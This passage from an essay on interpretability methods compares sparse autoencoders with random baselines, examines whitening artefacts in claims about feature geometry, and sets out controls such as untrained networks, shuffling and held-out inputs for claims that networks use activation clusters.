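A test of causal editing separated ordinary SAEs from fixed random directions more clearly. In one example, the researchers transferred some of the SAE's values for "Tokyo" to "Paris", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the first attribute and at preserving the others, so an edit with no effect would score 0.5. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 and fixed random directions 0.57 to 0.62, which is between a third and a half of the ordinary SAEs' improvement over 0.5. Random directions could improve the score because the researchers trained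 a mask to choose which values to transfer, and a large random dictionary offers many combinations. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for particular directions unless random ones fail at the same task.

### Concepts chosen at random

Geometric claims about concepts can fail in a similar way. One paper reported that a language model represents categories as polytopes with a concept at each corner, and that concepts at different levels of a hierarchy have perpendicular directions in a specific sense. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and found the same polytopes. Random concepts, and even concepts with opposite meanings, also passed the test for perpendicular directions.

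They attribute this to whitening, a step that stretches and rotates the space until the data have equal variance in every direction. Whitening can create regular shapes by itself. It turns any three points in a plane that do not lie on one line into an equilateral triangle. More generally, it makes n + 1 points that span n dimensions equally distant from one another.

Whitening does not make the distances between a language model's words exactly equal, because the model has far more words than dimensions. But in a high-dimensional space with no dominant direction, almost any two concepts are nearly perpendicular, and small sets of concepts form nearly regular shapes. The model may still arrange its concepts meaningfully, but this analysis would have found the reported geometry even if it did not.

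### Structure that the network ignores

Comparing a trained network with a random one cannot reveal every mistake, because the trained network's activations can contain structure that its later layers do not use. Some researchers argue that this is a general weakness of analysing one layer's activations on their own. The features that best describe the activations may not be the ones the network uses in its computation.

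Suppose a network adds two numbers, and its hidden layer copies them. If the recorded inputs all lie near (1, 1) or (9, 9), the hidden activations form two clear clusters. But the network has no separate states for small and large numbers, and it would add 5 and 5 in the same way.

A network's computation can also create clusters. For example, a network can output the absolute value of x by adding two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If the inputs range in size from 0.5 to 1, with both signs equally common, the hidden patterns cluster around (0.75, 0) and (0, 0.75). The first principal component separates positive from negative inputs and accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. The output depends only on the sum of the two units, so this component does not affect it, even though the labels "positive" and "negative" are correct and the network needs both units.

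An SAE can also combine features that the network uses separately. For red and blue squares and circles, it could learn four directions for the four combinations, with one active at a time, or separate directions for the two colours and two shapes, with two active at a time. A penalty on the number of active directions favours the combinations, even if later layers use colour and shape separately. The same penalty would favour separate features if three features from each of two groups were active together, because representing every pairing would take nine active directions instead of six. In both cases the result depends on the statistics of the inputs, regardless of what the later layers do.

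Critics of this argument reply that interventions can show which features matter. In the network that ignores signs, moving the pattern from (0.75, 0) to (0, 0.75) leaves the output unchanged, which would show that the clusters do not affect it. Interventions work well for ruling out clusters that have no effect, but less well for identifying the right features among those that have one. For example, raising only the first hidden unit changes the output, but the output depends on the sum of both units. The output weights, (1, 1), give the relevant direction directly, which is a reason to use weights or gradients alongside the activations.

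Another reply is that a description can be useful even if it divides things differently from the network. An analyst who finds a "red square" feature learns that the pattern represents something red and square. This is enough for checking what information is present, but it helps little in predicting how the network will treat a red triangle. Researchers also can't tell what a feature is about from weights alone, without inputs. The argument is therefore a reason to combine activations with other evidence, but not to stop studying them.

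### Controls for a cluster claim

Before claiming that a network uses certain clusters as states, a researcher should repeat the analysis on an untrained version. If the same clusters appear, they are not evidence of learning, although the network may still use them. The scale of the random weights can affect this comparison. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with random weights at the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than the models at initialization did.

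Shuffling can test several things, depending on what the researcher shuffles:

- Shuffling each unit's activity levels across inputs preserves the distribution of every unit but destroys the relations between units. Clusters that depend on those relations should disappear.
- Shuffling the labels shows how well the clusters would match categories such as "noun" and "verb" by chance.
- Shuffling the words of a text before the network reads it removes each word's typical context.

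A control using thoroughly shuffled text would have answered Plate's objection to Elman's tree. In such text, nouns and verbs come after the same mixture of words. If their average activation patterns still formed separate groups, the separation would have to come from how the network processes the words themselves. Shuffling the order of the activation patterns after recording them would not work as a control, because neither PCA nor the clustering methods described here use that order.

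Held-out inputs can show whether the groups fit only the recorded points. Suppose k-means divides 200 random points in 1,000 independent dimensions into 20 groups of about ten. The group centres reduce the squared error by about a tenth or more because each point helps to determine its own centre. A new point would typically be further from even the nearest centre than from the average of all 200 points. But passing this test with new inputs of the same kind is not enough, because Hennig's rectangle splits in nearly the same place every time even though it has no gap. The researcher should also try inputs that might fall between the clusters, such as (5, 5) in the network that adds.

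The researcher should also move an activation pattern from one cluster to another, as Gupta and colleagues did with the weekdays, and compare the effect with that of a move of the same size within a cluster. Any part of the intervention fitted to data also needs a test on new examples and a comparison with random directions. It remains to be tested whether the borders that Janiak and colleagues found between pairs of prompts coincide with the gaps that a cluster analysis would find.
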